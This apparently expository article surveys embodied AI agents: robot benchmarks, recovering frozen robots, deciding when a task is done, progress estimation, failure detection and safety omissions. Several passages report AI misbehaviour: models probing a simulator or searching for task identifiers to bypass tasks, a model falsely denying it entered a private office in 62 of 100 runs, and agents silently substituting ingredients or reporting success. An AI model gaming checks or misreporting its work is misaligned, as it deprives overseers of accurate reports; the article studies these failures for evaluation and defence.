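GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a destination. Yet in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and no attempt at the laundry ended with any items in the washing machine. Both tasks have simple plans but are difficult because the robot must hold a dish at the right angle or gather up a soft pile of clothes.

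Robots' Last Exam isolates the effect of the body by giving the same models the same jobs in two forms. In one, a model controls two free-floating grippers and a movable camera. Claude Fable 5.2 completed five of the 16 jobs this way, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed one. In the other, the grippers belong to a simulated mobile robot with two arms, so the model must also work within the limits of the robot's joints and base. None of the nine models completed a job this way. Each model tried each job only once, which makes the ranking uncertain, but Fable's drop from five to zero suggests that the body itself added serious difficulty.

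新浪科技 also breaks down how the models used their tools on the complete jobs with floating grippers:

| Model | Moving the grippers (%) | Looking (%) | Writing code and managing files (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60 | About 2 | 38 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Qwen 4 Max and Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83–87 | 13–17 | 0 |

These are shares of tool requests, so they don't show how long each activity took. Fable used some of its code to process camera images and make details easier to see. It also checked the state of the job and corrected its movements as it went, which may explain part of its lead. Fable took about five hours per job on average, which is far too slow for everyday tasks such as making coffee.

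The general model has much less to control in HomeBody, the humanoid that Huh and colleagues equipped with ready-made skills. To open a drawer, for example, a skill lines the hand up with the handle, hooks it and walks the robot backward. If the hand misses, the skill can retry without returning the whole problem to the model. Each skill reports its outcome to the model, which can choose something else if the skill still fails.

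In an unfamiliar kitchen, the robot gathered coffee bags and threw away spoiled cartons. In another demonstration, it found medicine in a closed drawer, handed it to a person and then threw out a carton. Two successful demonstrations can't establish a success rate, but they show that a general model can complete a long physical job without working out every joint movement, provided someone has already built the skills it needs. HomeBody had no skill for gathering a pile of laundry.

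### Getting a frozen robot moving again

Deleting pauses from the training data to prevent freezes can also remove movements that matter. People slow down when a task needs precision, so a filter that removes small movements also deletes some of the most careful parts of a demonstration. When Chen and colleagues combined such a filter with longer batches of movements, the share of failed attempts that contained a freeze fell from 84.9% to 3.5%, but overall success often fell too, even after extensive tuning.

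Filtering can also distort time. The rule in *SCAP* (2026) deletes every step in which the joints and gripper barely move, however short the pause, and joins the remaining steps, so a batch of 32 movements no longer represents a fixed amount of time. This is harmless if the operator was only thinking, but if the operator was waiting for a microwave to finish, the edited demonstration goes straight from pressing the start button to opening the door.

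Chen and colleagues had better results when they left the pauses in and intervened during a freeze. Their software monitors the robot's joints. When they have barely moved for several steps, it sends the arm part of the way back toward its starting position:

$$a = 0.6\,s_{\text{now}} + 0.4\,s_{\text{start}}$$

Here $s_{\text{now}}$ and $s_{\text{start}}$ are the current and starting joint angles. A joint that started at 0° and froze at 50° gets a command to move back to 30°. The network then resumes control with a slightly different view, which may lead it to output a movement instead of a pause. For the physical hand, the software instead raised the arm by five centimetres.

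| Test of moving back after a freeze | Change in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nine simulated tasks, average | +4.4 |
| Putting a plate on a rack, different type of network | +10.0 |
| Putting fruit in a bowl, different type of network | +5.0 |
| Plugging in a physical connector | +15 to +35 |

The first result is the most reliable, with 1,000 attempts at each task. The physical test had only 20 attempts for each method and connector, so the improvement was three to seven more successes. Random disturbances helped less than moving the arm back. The method also helped little in simulated insertion tasks, where the objects often ended up in positions so unusual that a small arm movement couldn't return the robot to a familiar situation.

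A robot can also learn from these recoveries. Chen and colleagues first trained the network on human demonstrations and the successes from 5,000 of its own attempts at each task. Adding another 250 ordinary attempts barely improved it, but adding attempts that included the backward movements did, because they showed how to get out of a difficult position. Training the network to be less likely to repeat the movements that had led to a freeze raised the success rate by another three percentage points on average.

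Moving back to the starting position isn't always safe. If the gripper is inside the microwave, the arm may hit the door frame on the direct route, so the robot needs a path that first takes the gripper out. The software also has to distinguish waiting from freezing. A robot waiting for the microwave to finish is as still as one that has frozen, so a detector that monitors only the joints would interrupt both.

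## How agents decide they are finished, and what they report

After every action, an agent has to decide whether the task is finished. An agent that wrongly decides it has finished usually also reports the task as done, and a person who trusts that report has no reason to check the work.

### Stopping too early and stopping too late

Suppose an agent has a probability $f$ of wrongly stopping after any step, and the task needs $n$ steps. If the errors are independent, the probability that it stops too early is

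$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If an agent has a 1% chance at each step of wrongly deciding it is finished, it has about a 39% chance of stopping early on a 50-step task. Getting that below 5% would require an error rate of about 0.1% per step.

The agent can also finish the task without detecting that it has. It might put the hot slice on the counter, pick it up again and carry it around the kitchen until it reaches its step limit.

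A stricter stopping test makes an agent less likely to stop early but more likely to miss that it has finished, just as demanding more evidence before each step reduces skipped steps but causes more loops. The table shows the effect on success, using invented numbers. It assumes that the agent does everything else correctly, finishes the work in 50 steps, and then has 20 more chances to notice that it is done before the step budget runs out.

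| Stopping test | Wrongly stops, per step | Notices it has finished, per step | Stops too early | Never notices | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1% | 50% | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| Strict | 0.1% | 10% | 5% | 12% | 84% |
| Very strict | 0.01% | 2% | 0.5% | 66% | 33% |

The best setting depends on the length of the task and how often the agent checks whether it is finished, because longer tasks and more frequent checks both give it more chances to stop early. With a 0.1% error rate per check, a monitor that checked ten times a second during a six-minute job would have a 97% chance of at least one false "finished". Checking every ten seconds would reduce that to under 4%.

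Real errors are less independent than the formula assumes. Consecutive camera images look alike, so a monitor that mistakes a cold slice for a hot one will probably do so again a tenth of a second later. The total risk is therefore lower than the formula predicts. But waiting for several positive results in a row also helps less than you might expect, and a temperature reading would add more information than another ten images.

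### Who decides that a task is complete

ALFRED's original network learned when to stop from demonstrations in which the expert does everything correctly and then issues a single Stop, so none of them show an expert putting down a cold slice and going back to heat it.

Later agents decided whether each sub-goal was finished. Suvaansh Bhambri, Byeonghwi Kim and Jonghyun Choi presented one such agent for ALFRED at the AAAI conference in 2023. Its master network switched between a network for walking and separate networks for each kind of interaction, and each switch depended on judging that the current stage was over. These smaller judgements are easier to make, but the potato task needs 11 of them, and an agent that made each one with 95% accuracy would get them all right in only 57% of attempts.

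Another approach is to show a vision-language model the scene and ask whether the task has succeeded. *ProgVLA* (2026) describes several such systems, including SuccessVQA, which answers from an image or video and the instruction. But an image sometimes doesn't show enough to tell. In *RoboUniverse-10K* (2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra placed a lid 6 millimetres off-centre and tilted 5.6 degrees. This was outside the permitted tolerance but looked almost identical to Claude Opus 5.5's successful attempt.

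Developers can also have a separate model check the agent's work. Sadhu, Chen and Pesaranghader (2025), in *VESTABENCH*, compared this with self-review on household planning tasks. After each trial, either the planning model reflected on its own attempt or GPT-4.1, a stronger model, reviewed it. The planner then tried again. These are the success rates on 50 tasks adapted from BEHAVIOR:

| Planner | No review (%) | Self-review, one round (%) | GPT-4.1 review, one round (%) | Self-review, three rounds (%) | GPT-4.1 review, three rounds (%) |
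|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60 | 72 | 78 | 84 | 84 |
| Qwen3-32B | 44 | 56 | 60 | 58 | 70 |

GPT-4.1 mini did as well with self-review as with a separate reviewer once it had three rounds. Qwen3-32B gained more from the stronger reviewer than from self-review. That reviewer was also a separate model, so the comparison can't show whether separation or strength helped.

The agent should also have no way to influence the check. In *RoboUniverse-10K*'s tests, weaker models tried to bypass the task in 11.4% of attempts and frontier models in 0.1%, for example by probing the simulator's software or searching the web for the task's identifier. None of them obtained privileged information, but a checker that relied on files the agent could edit would be vulnerable.

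### Estimating progress from video

Several research groups have recently built models that monitor a robot and estimate how much of its task is complete. A planner can use the estimate to decide when to start the next step. The estimate can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns from scores for its own attempts.

The simplest target for training a model to estimate progress is elapsed time, which ALFRED's first progress monitor used. *ProcVLM* (2026) objects that time-based targets can confuse the passage of time with progress and miss unfinished steps or a robot that is stuck. Its method assigns each sub-task a share of the total progress and distributes that share according to how much the scene changes during the sub-task. The model also works out which actions remain before it estimates progress. Yet *ProgVLA* reports consistent gains on long tasks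 from training a small robot model to estimate progress using elapsed time alone. Both claims can be true, since elapsed time misleads mainly when the robot gets stuck.

Even an accurate percentage can hide a skipped step. An agent that completes every sub-goal of the potato task except heating the slice has done 10 of 11, or 91%, so software that stops the robot at 90% would end the task with the slice unheated.

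*Grana* (2026) describes a model that selects the unfinished sub-task from a list of written descriptions, then estimates progress within it. The model's output is more useful for catching skips because it identifies the missing step. After adapting to each task with 15 labelled recordings, the model had the lowest average error of the models compared on five tasks with up to 18 sub-tasks.

*Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* (2026) gives a model new video frames and its previous lists of completed and remaining steps. The model updates both lists, then estimates what percentage of the task is complete. Its instructions allow it to merge, split or reorder steps, so it can correct a bad plan but could also drop a step that still matters.

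*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) addresses images that could come from more than one stage of a task. Its model, REMORA, uses earlier images and predicts a probability for each level of progress. In the ambiguous view at the microwave, for instance, the robot may have completed eight or nine of 11 sub-goals. A single estimate might be 77%, which is wrong in either case. With separate probabilities, the model can keep both possibilities open until it has evidence to distinguish them.

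The wording of a prompt can also make a model stricter. In one comparison, *SOLE-R1* (2026) had Gemini models estimate progress from the previous and current images. It warned them in the prompt that the last estimate might be wrong and that progress could fall, and asked them to estimate conservatively when unsure. Caution is sensible when the estimate serves as a reward, since overestimates could teach the robot to make a task look finished. But if the robot uses the same estimate to decide when to stop, caution will also delay some correct stops.

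### Noticing that something went wrong

An agent that is about to declare success needs to notice any mishap on the way. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FAER*, tested this with 3,323 simulated household episodes in which the agent dropped an object, failed to pick one up or went to the wrong place to find one. A model received the instruction, the history of actions and usually four images from the latest part of the episode. It then answered four questions:

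1. Has anything unexpected happened?
2. What type of failure was it?
3. What exactly happened?
4. What should the agent do next?

Half of the test cases contained no failure, so a model that always gave the same answer to the first question would score 50%. The table shows accuracy on each question and the share of real failures the model noticed.

| Model | Real failures noticed (%) | Detection (%) | Type (%) | Description (%) | Next action (%) |
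|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.9 | 70.6 | 74.7 | 60.5 | 77.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.3 | 70.9 | 81.4 | 44.0 | 69.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.0 | 59.4 | 74.7 | 31.7 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 39.5 | 62.3 | 66.7 | 36.2 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.2 | 50.1 | 50.1 | 10.7 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 93.3 | 51.3 | 34.3 | 3.5 | 35.6 |

Most models were biased towards answering that nothing had gone wrong. The smallest Qwen model gave that answer almost every time. Llama had the opposite bias, flagging 93% of the failures but also about 91% of the normal cases.

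Correcting a failure was easy once it had been identified. When Song and colleagues gave GPT-4o the right answers to the first three questions, it chose the right next action 99.7% of the time, and it did equally well without images. This is partly because the remedies are simple, such as picking up dropped cereal. An irreversible mistake, such as slicing an apple that should have stayed whole, would be harder to recover from.

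Poor vision only partly explains why detection is difficult. A text-only Qwen2.5 model of the same size as the largest in the table was given accurate descriptions from the simulator instead of images. It detected 72.5% of failures, compared with 39.5% for the vision model, but its detection accuracy was still only 73.6% because it often made mistakes when comparing the facts with what the task required.

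The scores would also be worse on a real job, where failures are much rarer than in the test. GPT-4o's results imply that it raised a false alarm in about 31% of normal cases. Suppose a robot takes 100 steps and five fail. At the same rates, the model would detect three or four of the failures and raise about 29 false alarms, so about one alarm in nine would be real. A robot that stopped to investigate every alarm would make very slow progress.

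Most of these models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do much better. The test may also be easier than detecting a skipped step, because each of its failures is an event, whereas the images show nothing going wrong when an agent walks past the microwave.

### Recovering in stages

When an agent does find a failure, it still has to decide whether to retry, fix something first, try another way or move on. *Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2025) separates these decisions and tests them on TEACh, the simulated household tasks used in Min and colleagues' study of needless actions. The agent is given the whole text-message conversation between the two people who recorded a task and has to carry out that task, which took people 117 actions on average.

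GPT-4o writes a plan, and ordinary software executes it one sub-goal at a time. If a sub-goal fails, the language model goes through up to three stages:

1. *Importance.* It asks whether the task really needs this sub-goal. If not, the agent skips it.
2. *Preconditions.* It looks for something the agent has to do first, such as emptying a full sink. The agent does that and retries.
3. *Workaround.* If no precondition is missing, it looks for another way to get the same result, such as using a different knife.

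A fourth stage runs after the plan ends. If the task has still not succeeded, the model compares the task with the state of the room and adds whatever is missing.

In familiar rooms, success rose from 24.9% without recovery to 36.5% with all four stages. The gain of about 11.5 points is absolute, and amounts to a relative improvement of 47%. In unfamiliar rooms, success rose from 22.1% to 31.2%. Farag and colleagues then removed stages to measure what each contributed in the familiar rooms:

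| Version | Tasks completed (%) | Change from full system (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All four stages | 36.5 | |
| Without importance | 33.7 | −2.8 |
| Without preconditions | 32.0 | −4.4 |
| Without workarounds | 35.4 | −1.1 |
| Without the final review | 32.0 | −4.4 |
| Without preconditions or the final review | 26.0 | −10.5 |
| No recovery | 24.9 | −11.6 |

Removing both the preconditions stage and the final review eliminated almost all of the gain. This loss was larger than the two separate losses added together, probably because the final review can catch some of the failures that a missing precondition causes. The percentages are out of 181 tasks, so only two fewer tasks succeeded without workarounds, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

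The precondition stage often couldn't fix the immediate problem. It identified an unmet precondition for 93% of the sub-goals that reached it, but only 14% of those sub-goals then succeeded. In a sample of 30 sub-goals that still failed, the model had misjudged the preconditions in four, the agent could not find an object in 16, and the agent failed to carry out a sensible correction in the other ten.

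The first stage makes skipping a deliberate choice. Skipping is right when, for example, the agent has failed to wash a mug that was already clean. But the choice depends on the model. GPT-4o classified 66% of failed sub-goals as important, while the small model Qwen2.5-7B classified only 25% as important. The system also gained less with Qwen, reaching 28.7% in familiar rooms.

The final review addresses premature stops. Of the tasks that succeeded only after this review, 63% did so because the model added steps it had left out or used objects it had not known about when planning. In the rest, it repeated a step that had failed, such as putting an object back where it belonged.

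However, the simulator told the agent that the task had failed, which is the hardest thing for an agent to work out. It also supplied accurate information about every object the agent had seen. A robot in a home would have to start the review without knowing whether anything was wrong. If it reviewed every job, it might find steps to "fix" in jobs it had already completed.

### Visible and silent failures

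A person can help with a failure they know about. If the robot reports that it cannot open the microwave, someone can point out the child lock. This is a *visible failure*. In a *silent failure*, the robot skips a step and reports success, so the person has no reason to intervene.

The difference depends partly on what the person can check. Someone who picks up the potato slice will feel that it's cold, but someone eating a salad can't tell that the robot never washed the knife. The robot's report matters most for steps that leave no trace in the final result.

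Agents that stop too early often fail silently. In earlier examples, an agent declared bread ready while it was still in the fridge, planners may have forgotten suspended jobs when they ended with a reply, and agents put objects down without heating or cooling them. In each case, the actions the agent took may all have worked.

An agent may also work around a problem without reporting it. When Farag and colleagues' agent could not find lettuce for a salad, the model proposed apples. A person might accept that, but only if the robot says something like "I couldn't find any lettuce, so I used apples." If it says only "the salad is ready," the person doesn't know there was a substitution to object to.

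A higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer unreported failures. Suppose one robot completes 60 of 100 jobs and reports half of its 40 failures, while another completes 80 but reports success on all 100. The second robot fails half as often, but each leaves 20 jobs unfinished without the person knowing.

### Leaving the toaster on

Safety steps are easy to omit because the requested result often looks the same without them. One task from Sadhu and colleagues is to make toast and put it on a plate. The success goal is that the slice is on the plate, and the safety goal is that the toaster is off, so a robot can meet the success goal while leaving the toaster on.

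GPT-4.1 mini, with one round of review by GPT-4.1, met the success goals in 64% of 39 tasks with electrical hazards and the safety goals in 46%. These tasks involve switching off or unplugging the right appliance, often at the right moment. On ten tasks with water hazards, it met the success goals in 90% and the safety goals in 70%. Sadhu and colleagues attribute the better results to simpler steps, such as turning off a tap. The benchmark also contains some harmful requests that the agent should avoid, so these figures measure more than forgotten steps.

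Explicit safety guidelines in its instructions helped GPT-4.1 mini meet the safety goals of the 50 BEHAVIOR tasks, which include no harmful requests. Without review, the guidelines raised the share of tasks in which it met those goals from 28% to 60%. With one round of review by GPT-4.1, they raised it only from 70% to 74%.

*IS-Bench* (2025) found a larger gap between completing tasks and completing them safely. GPT-4o completed 81.3% of its household tasks but only 33.8% safely, even with a general reminder to consider hazards, so about 58% of the tasks it completed violated a safety condition. When a risky action required a precaution beforehand, the best models took it only about a quarter of the time.

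The benchmark also tested the models with different amounts of help. Prompting them to reason about safety improved compliance but reduced task completion. The models could usually follow safety conditions when given the exact rules, which showed that their main weakness was recognising hazards for themselves. A household owner could therefore prevent some omissions by stating the rule, but would have to think of the hazard first.

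The timing of a check also matters, because a check at the end of a task can find a stove left on, but not metal that the robot put in the microwave and took out again. *EMBGuard* (2026) explains that *IS-Bench* checks some conditions before each action and others only after the task ends.

Software can state rules about timing precisely. *SENTINEL* (2025) writes them in temporal logic, a formal language for what must hold over a sequence of events, and checks agents' actions against them. One of its rules for household appliances is

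$$G\big(\text{unplugged} \rightarrow (\text{off}\; U\; \text{plugged in})\big)$$

$G$ means "at every moment" and $U$ means "until". Whenever an appliance is unplugged, it has to stay off until someone plugs it in again. A rule against leaving a stove on could take the form

$$G\big(\text{stove on} \rightarrow F\,(\text{stove off})\big)$$

where $F$ means "at some later moment". If the agent tries to end the task while the stove is on, the software can refuse. The check doesn't depend on the model remembering the stove, though it does depend on a sensor that detects whether the stove is on and a person who wrote the rule.

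### When the report itself is false

A false report can be an honest mistake, as when the robot reports that the slice is hot because it believes the microwave ran. But the robot can also report that the slice is hot when it has evidence that the slice is cold.

| The slice is cold, and the agent... | What it reports | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| Believes that it is hot | "The slice is hot" | Misperception or a wrong record |
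| Has not checked | "The slice is hot" | An unsupported claim |
| Knows or suspects that it is cold | "The slice is hot" | False reporting |
| Knows or suspects that it is cold | "The slice may still be cold" | A visible failure |

In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, published by Anthropic in December 2026, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues found evidence of both misperception and false reporting. They tested each of the company's five latest generally available Claude models in the same six everyday situations, both as written hypotheticals and while the model controlled a simulated robot.

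The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in writing, but when they controlled the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings and became much less safe. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. A model that would refuse a written request to give a toddler a knife may still hand one over if it doesn't recognise the situation through the robot's cameras.

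Claude Fable 5.1's most striking failure was denying, in 62 of 100 simulations, that it had entered a private office when it knew or suspected that it had. Better vision would not fix this, because the model already had reason to think its answer was false. The other 38 runs weren't necessarily honest, since the 62 excludes any in which the robot entered the office without realising it.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues warn that they designed the experiments to provoke failures, so the results do not reflect real-world rates. A robot in an ordinary office might lie about where it had been far less than 62% of the time. The comparison between writing and acting is more informative, and it suggests that text-only tests can greatly overestimate how safely and honestly a model will behave when controlling a robot. *SayDo* (2026) compares chat with robot control for similar reasons, using six models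 and hazards such as mixing bleach with acid or starting a fire near fabric.

Misperception and false reporting need different remedies. An agent that misreads the scene needs better sensors, another view or a direct test, such as measuring the slice's temperature. If an agent's report contradicts its own evidence, it needs training to report honestly, including when it broke a rule. The final message can be the same in both cases, so an investigator needs to know what the agent had observed and concluded before it answered.

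An independent log can expose either kind of false report. If the robot's navigation software records its position, the log will show that it was in the office, whether the model misidentified the room or deliberately reported that the robot never entered it. The log helps only if someone compares it with the report, or if software does so before the robot reports the job done.
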